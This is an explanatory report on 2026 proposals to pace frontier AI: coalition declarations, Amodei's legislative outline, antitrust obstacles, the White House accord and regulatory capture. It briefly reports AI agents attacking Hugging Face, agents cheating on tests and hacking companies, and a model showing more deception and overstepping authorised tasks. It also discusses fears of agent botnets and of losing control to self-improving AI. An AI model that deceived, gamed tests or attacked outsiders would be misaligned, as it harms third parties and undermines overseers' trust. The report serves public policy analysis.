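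In March 2026 a broader coalition repeated the demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition also wants independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, and an end to systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. For present harms, it proposes making companies liable for defective AI, protecting children from manipulative chatbots and requiring tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thinking. Supporters can address present and future harms together, and voters may prefer that. In the coalition's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 73 percent wanted children protected and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

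The AFL-CIO's technology institute, Weingarten's union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all endorsed the declaration. Unions that reject a data-centre moratorium can consistently endorse the declaration, since a ban on a future kind of AI does not stop construction now.

### Pacing against prohibition

The declaration's endorsers also include the main groups that campaign for a halt. PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Malo Bourgon endorsed the declaration on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for longer than most organizations and wants an internationally enforced halt.

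Bourgon also signed the September letter to the Senate, and at least eight of the 20 organisations behind that letter had endorsed the declaration. The coalition described its demands to the Senate as a minimum. The eight organisations' support for binding standards therefore does not mean that such standards would satisfy them, just as signing "Pacing the Frontier" does not necessarily mean supporting a slowdown.

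MIRI's Nate Soares thinks the employees' letter understates the danger. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he writes that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation between 2 and 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it immediately. He also doubts that the security measures and oversight the letter is meant to gain time for could contain self-improving machines. thezvi shares some of these complaints but defends the wording, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

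The two sides disagreed again after Amodei outlined possible legislation on 30 November 2026. One of his ideas is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under such rules, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, and that companies would then carry on as before with official approval.

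That objection is strong, but it also applies to the prohibition, since scientists would need the same missing knowledge before they could agree to lift it. In the meantime, Amodei's rules would let a company continue if its model passes imperfect tests, whereas a prohibition would make it stop. People who think a single mistake could be fatal will prefer the prohibition, while those who expect tests to catch most problems, or fear that less careful countries would carry on, will prefer Amodei's rules.

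### The case for not slowing down

Many researchers oppose both. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, called the 2023 moratorium a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could make every team stop, and that it would set a bad precedent for them to halt technologies they do not understand. Many of the 2023 signatories would have accepted his first point, since they asked for government action if the labs did not agree. "Pacing the Frontier" is partly a response to his second, as it calls for governments to acquire the necessary expertise before they need it.

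The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades because organisations take a long time to change how they work. On this view, society would have time to adapt without anyone slowing the developers. They also warn that confining powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

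This argument is most persuasive when applied to hospitals, banks and other customers. It is less persuasive when applied to developers, whose staff can use a new model as soon as it exists. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted the model mainly responsible. But the attack did limited harm and Hugging Face contained it without OpenAI's help, which suggests that investing in resilience helps.

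Another worry is that a slowdown would never end. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the employees' letter but promised to fight any permanent pause, and fears a bureaucracy that keeps adding requirements nobody can meet. Another objection is that calls for delay come too soon, as Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 letter did.

Supporters of slowing reply that extra time is more useful now than it used to be. One commenter whom thezvi quotes says AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster that six extra months might decide how things turn out. The commenter used to consider delay pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have changed nothing. In Gan's model, faster safety research would reduce the number of months needed for each halving of the risk. But agents also speed up work on capabilities, so the extra months help only if companies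 spend them on safety.

### Whether to believe companies that ask for rules

After Amodei, Musk and Altman called for more guardrails in September 2026, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told reporters that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself. According to Common Dreams, Greer accepted that the executives' warnings deserved attention but wanted lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and affected communities rather than let companies design the rules.

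Greer also said that people can't really trust anything these billionaires say. That goes too far, because the danger of recursive self-improvement does not depend on who describes it, and many people with no stake in an AI company describe it similarly. The narrower objection to companies writing their own rules is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI helped word a letter that does not yet call for OpenAI to do anything.

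Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of what Amodei writes, but says that Anthropic had by then supported exactly one federal bill, which contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. As a test, he suggests that someone draft a bill containing those measures, so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it in public.

### What the calls changed

The 2023 letter called for a pause, but no leading developer paused. Its signatories also asked for audits, liability and tracking of large computing clusters. Some later laws deal with similar matters, but this does not show that the letter influenced them. The 2025 statement's clearest effect is on another campaign document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats its demand almost word for word. A bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also ban superintelligence, but they introduced it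 eleven months after the statement and shortly after a series of AI incidents, so the statement's influence on it is less clear.

"Pacing the Frontier" prompted statements from OpenAI and Anthropic that endorsed it by name or repeated its central request. The statements did not mark a change of mind, since Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios, and OpenAI had worked on the letter. OpenAI did change its conduct by pausing some of its training, but Altman attributes that decision to the Hugging Face breach.

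The lawmakers behind three state laws also point to the incidents, describing reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September. Campaigners and legislators overlap somewhat. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, signed the coalition's letter to the Senate two weeks later.

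Amodei's outline of 30 November includes mandatory independent testing and would leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections. The coalition's letter had asked for both ten weeks earlier and may have influenced him. But he had called for a slowdown several days before the letter, and the summer's incidents had given him the same reasons to act.

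## Why AI developers back limits that also bind their rivals

Anthropic could follow most of Amodei's November outline without waiting for Congress, and it already follows some of it. Amodei wants a law for the rest so that it covers every frontier company at once. This is conditional support, a willingness to accept a limit if it also binds competitors. Anthropic had also offered it in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

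Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to its own rules. When the company loosened its safety policy, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic promises to match rivals' safety efforts under the new policy, which constrains the company much less than the old one did.

### A two-company game

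A simple game shows how a company can sincerely prefer a slower industry and race anyway. Two companies each choose to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting profit and safety together.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| **Company races** | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

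If the rival slows, a company gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

Suppose a law penalizes any company that races. If the penalty is above 1, a company whose rival slows gets less by racing than the 3 it would get by slowing, so once both have slowed, neither gains by going back to racing. But if the penalty is below 2, racing is still the better response to a rival that races, so two companies that distrust each other may both keep racing. With a penalty of 1.5, a company does better by slowing only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to slow. With a penalty of 1.2, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure.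 Above 2, slowing is best whatever the rival does, so the companies no longer need to trust each other.

Inspection can partly replace a penalty. Suppose the companies collect these amounts every month, and each promises to slow for as long as the other does. A company that secretly races gains 1 a month until its rival finds out, then loses 1 a month because both are racing. If the rival takes three months to find out, cheating benefits the company only if the race ends less than six months after the cheating begins. Faster detection shortens that six-month window, which is one reason to want evaluators inside every company. The agreement is weakest when a company believes it is close to a decisive lead.

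The game has only two players, but there are more than two frontier developers, some of them in China, and one that keeps racing can change the calculation for the others. A company that is behind may also value a slowdown differently from the leader. The table leaves out customers and the public. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high face the same choices as these companies, and the public is better off if their agreement collapses.

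The numbers also depend on the assumption that a company would rather win the race than have nobody run it. A company that thought racing was likely to kill everyone would value racing so little that it would slow down whatever its rival did. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic answers that stopping alone could let less cautious developers catch up. That is a reason to stay in the race only if Anthropic's presence makes the eventual winner safer.

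### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

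His plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In an example from *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate must pass alignment checks before anyone develops it further. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

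Evaluators let rivals see whether a company is racing, but they do not make it slow down. To do that, Amodei prefers regulation to a pact because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

The second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for such a law, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

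1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both release and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators work inside each company, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
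5. **Pacing.** Companies may not train or deploy models past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify them tightly enough. Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 alongside its own internal policy, and a less willing company could file a document that satisfied the law and told regulators little.

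The waiting period is the most concrete limit on speed. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help design the next one, and a qualified agency could lengthen that period substantially. People would have time to study the model, and the company could still use it for other things. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, with an exemption for safety and security research.

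The gap between 14 days and 90 is a fair measure of how conditional the support is. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that waits alone could lose about a sixth of that lead in 14 days, two-thirds in 60 days and all of it in 90. Those are upper limits, because its staff can keep using older models to develop the successor. If all its rivals have to wait too, it can keep its lead.

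Häggström calculates that if control is lost after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would give humanity 84 more days. The calculation counts only the delay itself. Two weeks of study could gain more time than that if it revealed a fault serious enough to make Anthropic stop, though the company has not said what it would need to find.

### Which executives agree

Besides Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of the September plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Parekh also lists Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. But agreeing that safety should catch up is easier than agreeing on a 90-day wait. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's legislative outline is more detailed, and more explicit about limits,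 than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagree with developers who back shared limits. Both have played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police' AI development* (2026)). Zuckerberg told the other companies to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel. Huang made a commercial argument, saying at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026)).

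On this view, new limits are unnecessary because an unsafe company will lose customers and anyone it injures can sue under existing liability law. The risk of losing customers does constrain a company when its customers are harmed, but less so when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was.

Liability does reach outsiders, and in the game it is a penalty on racing. If racing has a 10 percent chance of causing harm for which a court would award 8 units, the expected penalty is 0.8, and both companies still race. An award of 15 raises the expected penalty to 1.5, which could be enough to keep both slow. But the penalty stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and he would still let people sue companies that comply with the new rules.

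### What the companies have done

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that it will last longer if security and alignment are not ready by January. He has also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic remains free to end them.

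Anthropic first explained the delay as protection against theft of the model, rather than as pacing, when it disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan website, which also quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and relabeled the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot rule that out, but the security explanation is somewhat credible because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits.

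Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, had failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI held back the finished model, but it presented a range of new products the day after its announcement and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding one model that failed its tests is different from slowing the whole series.

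Other releases also went ahead. Ten days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, along with Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations only. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product. That matches what Amodei wrote, but customers saw little sign of a slowdown for more than two months after he called for one.

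The companies have given investors reasons to expect speed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. Data centres cost money even when the next model is delayed. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any listing. Its prospectus calls a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases essential to staying at the frontier, and warns that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. OpenAI postponed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

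Restraint does not always lower a company's share price. On the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading. Shareholders may have thought the measures would make the company safer, or that they were too small to matter. Their reaction to a 90-day wait that rivals did not share would better show how much delay they would accept.

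### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that prefer to slow down together could agree to do so, but their agreement might violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. However, they automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to stop developing or releasing models could count as an agreement to limit output.

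A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, where the harm would fall mostly on third parties. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

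The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. The risk is higher if several companies sign separate contracts with one auditor whose findings trigger pauses, and highest if they sign a formal pact. Notification, verification and consequences for cheating would give rivals more reason to trust a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

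On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Even executives who only agree with each other in public now have to consider how a court might interpret their statements.

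Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts also pointed to an earlier official statement allowing competitors to share cybersecurity information. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because sharing details of an incident is much safer legally than agreeing on how much computing power each company may use, one of the limits Holland & Knight expects pacing to involve.

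An antitrust waiver looks unlikely for now. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request both regulation and an exemption. Smaller competitors likewise accuse such companies of regulatory capture. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. So a developer that wants its rivals to slow down has a legal reason, as well as a strategic one, to ask Congress for a rule instead of negotiating an agreement with them.

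### The White House Accord

Six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for the companies. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence' accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text.

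| Clause | What the companies promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Each develops its own technology safely | What counts as safe |
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking | How well the controls must work |
| Internal team | To check the controls and fix problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, and by what standard it judges |
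| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that staff fix problems | What happens if they don't |
| Regular meetings | To develop common standards and best practices | Whether any company must adopt them |
| Future law | Nothing; it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law | When, and by whom |

The clause on internal controls covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models too. The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that intended its controls to do little could still pass.

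The accord has no clause about speed, so a company could keep every promise in it and train its next model as fast as before. That helps explain how executives who disagree about pacing could all sign. The opening clause matches what Zuckerberg and Huang had been saying about each company's own responsibility. Amodei, who called the accord "a start", got outside evaluation and a mention of future law. Trump had promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

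NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties or means of enforcement. In the game, companies therefore face no penalty for racing except embarrassment. A voluntary accord also cannot exempt the companies from antitrust law when they meet to agree on standards.

The government has since added deadlines. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet and review compliance by the January date. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they are still promises, and the White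 House announced no penalty for missing them.

The task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Any later law would probably depend on government testers, whose independence is already in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to one of its own offices. This matters to companies that want a rule to bind their rivals equally, because an agency that answers to politicians could be stricter with some companies than with others.

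### The facial recognition precedent

Technology companies have limited their own sales before while asking for a law. In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to police. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its product, Rekognition, for one year and said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law.

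Amazon and Microsoft had called for national legislation before 2020, but they made their promises without waiting for it, whereas Amodei wants the law before Anthropic accepts a 60-day wait. Their promises also cost them much less, because police sales were a tiny part of their revenue and Microsoft said it had not been selling to American police departments. Giving up those sales did not put either company behind in its main business, but a long delay might do that to a frontier developer.

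Congress did not legislate in that time. Members introduced a bill in June 2020 to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but it did not pass. States and cities did more. Vermont banned most police use in 2020, and Maine restricted it tightly in 2021. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's explicit approval, then allowed it under conditions a year later.

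Meanwhile, police could buy from companies that had made no such promise. One of them, Clearview AI, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. The suspensions kept three large companies out of the market but left it open to others, and conditional supporters of an AI slowdown say they fear the same outcome.

The promises lasted longer than the year Amazon had planned, but they were narrow. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in May 2021. The suspension covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and in early 2024 it emerged that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching, and said the system was not the general-purpose software it had given up. Microsoft added a restriction in 2024, when it barred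 American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

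## Telling public-spirited support from self-interest

A developer that asks Congress to regulate its rivals may want safety, an advantage over those rivals, or both. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking such an advantage by "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks held that post until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council.

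### Capture and two related ideas

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated firms, or some of them, at the public's expense. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in his best-known article. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He expected industries to seek control over market entry more eagerly than cash subsidies, because newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket calls the article's most famous line an overclaim.

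A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Regulation can also hold back a competing industry, as Stigler showed with American railways and trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed most with railways, and also where the roads were worse, so the limits probably protected both the railways and the roads. The limits count as capture only if the public lost more than it gained.

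Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and that bootleggers like the same laws because they shut down the legal competition. His theory explains how such laws win support and pass, but the laws themselves may be good or bad.

In the AI debate, the campaign groups would be the Baptists and the developers would be the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because a Sunday closing law puts no new limit on bootleggers, whereas the rules Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic.

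### The charge against AI developers

Sacks has made his case in posts and podcasts over more than a year. It has four steps:

1. Safety rules impose fixed costs, since an audit or a risk assessment costs roughly the same whatever the company earns.
2. Large companies can absorb those costs.
3. Small companies, and developers of open-weight models that anyone can download, cannot.
4. The rules therefore protect the companies already on top.

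Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 million would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 percent. If both normally keep 20 percent of revenue as profit, the small company goes from a profit of $4 million to a loss of $6 million, while the large company's profit falls from $4 billion to $3.99 billion.

The large company does not necessarily gain. At the same profit margin, it needs $50 million of extra sales to recover its $10 million. If the small company closed and every customer switched, the large one would gain only $20 million of sales, so three such companies would have to close for it to profit from the rule. Backing the rule therefore makes commercial sense mainly if the rule stops many small companies or one that would have become a serious rival.

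Amodei replies that the rules can exempt small companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei says Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, a $10 million cost would be 2 percent of revenue. Politics can also favour small firms. Stigler notes that when the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent.

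The two men also disagree about computing-power thresholds. On 30 November 2026, Sacks attacked a proposal to regulate models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which he attributed to Anthropic's lobbyists. He objected that leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, so the rules would reach many smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The South Korean news site OhmyNews also quotes him as saying that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would presumably inherit every obligation.

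Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This weakens the objection, because a threshold of 10²⁷ would miss those models, and so would SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. Sacks is still right that 10²⁵ would cover some much smaller companies, but adding a revenue threshold would exempt most of them while still covering Anthropic.

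Exemptions for small companies do less to help open-weight models. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), Sacks warns that regulators may end up applying the same standards to open and closed models, although nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model after release. Amodei gives the same fact as a reason why open models are harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore both protect the public and exclude open models. Fixed costs have little to do with that exclusion. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that supports Sacks, names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, and Meta could afford those costs, having made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025.

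Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than small restaurants do. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison with AI fits routine inspections better than a regime in which models must wait for approval. Sacks calls such a regime a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

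Sacks's complaint about evaluators is closer to capture in the everyday sense, where a company controls the people who are supposed to check it. He says METR, which Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall adds that two wealthy backers of Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups, so Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers would share some funders. Both men were funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so their concern about AI safety probably came before their investment. The conflict of interest remains, but a law could reduce it by having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

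### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products, fits Yandle's theory well. Health groups and Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, both campaigned for it. Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics called it the Marlboro Protection Act after Philip Morris's leading brand.

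The nickname had some basis. The law restricts advertising, which a new brand needs more than Marlboro does. It also requires new products to get FDA authorisation, but let cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 stay on sale. It banned clove and fruit flavours but exempted menthol, a large American business. Indonesia, which exported most of the clove cigarettes, won a World Trade Organization ruling in 2012 that the ban was discriminatory. On the other hand, companies pay for the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share, so Philip Morris pays the most.

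The law probably improved public health. The economist Charles Courtemanche and two colleagues estimated that the flavour ban made teenagers about 17 percent less likely to smoke cigarettes, although some switched to cigars, pipes or menthol. Adult smoking fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to under 12 percent in 2022, but it was already falling, and higher taxes and e-cigarettes also contributed.

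Philip Morris did not clearly win the commercial advantage that its rivals feared. Its share of cigarette sales slipped somewhat over the following decade. In 2013, the first new cigarettes that the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones were Lorillard's, and in 2021 the first e-cigarette it authorised was R.J. Reynolds's. Small e-cigarette makers did much worse, since few could afford the studies the FDA wanted and most failed to get authorisation. This supports Sacks's point about fixed costs, although two of the companies that benefited had fought the law.

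### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could carry paying passengers without a federal licence, often in a cheap army-surplus biplane that nobody had inspected. A crash by a careless pilot scared customers and investors away from careful companies too. Aviation firms therefore asked the federal government to regulate them, and President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and run navigation aids such as beacons.

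The industry was deeply involved. William MacCracken, the department's first head of aviation, had been an airline's lawyer and had helped draft the law. The rules also drove out some pilots whose old aircraft could not pass inspection. But airline passenger numbers rose from fewer than 6,000 in 1926 to about 170,000 in 1929, and passenger deaths per mile fell by roughly 90% between 1930 and 1940. Better aircraft and the enthusiasm that followed Charles Lindbergh's 1927 Atlantic flight explain part of these changes.

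The airline industry did eventually close to newcomers, mostly because of later measures. From 1930 the Post Office steered mail contracts to a few large airlines, and a 1938 law gave federal officials control over who could fly which routes. Stigler reported in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a new major airline since 1938. The 1926 law let a company fly if it met the safety standard, but the 1938 law let officials turn away a company that met it. Legislators designing an approval process for AI models could copy either law.

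### What a reader can check

One useful sign is whether a supporter accepts costs before its rivals do. Philip Morris did poorly on this because it kept selling "light" cigarettes until the law banned the word in 2010. In September 2026 Sacks proposed a similar test for Anthropic and OpenAI, telling them to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for anything in return. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

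Anthropic has since delayed a training run. Amodei lists earlier sacrifices in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost a good part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026. Its filters against biological weapons are also strict enough that competitors advertise more permissive models. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws, lists counterexamples, including $500 billion of computing deals and the loosening of Anthropic's safety policy. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

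Outsiders can't always confirm a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run. A company could fix this by publishing such dates in advance. Failing the test also proves less than Sacks suggests, because even a sincere company may race if it expects its rivals to.

Another useful sign is whether the supporter backs rules that bind itself most. The aviation firms asked for inspections of their own aircraft. Philip Morris accepted the largest fees, but it also accepted advertising limits that were harder on challengers. The waiting period Amodei proposes would bind his own company, though a leading company loses little if everyone waits.

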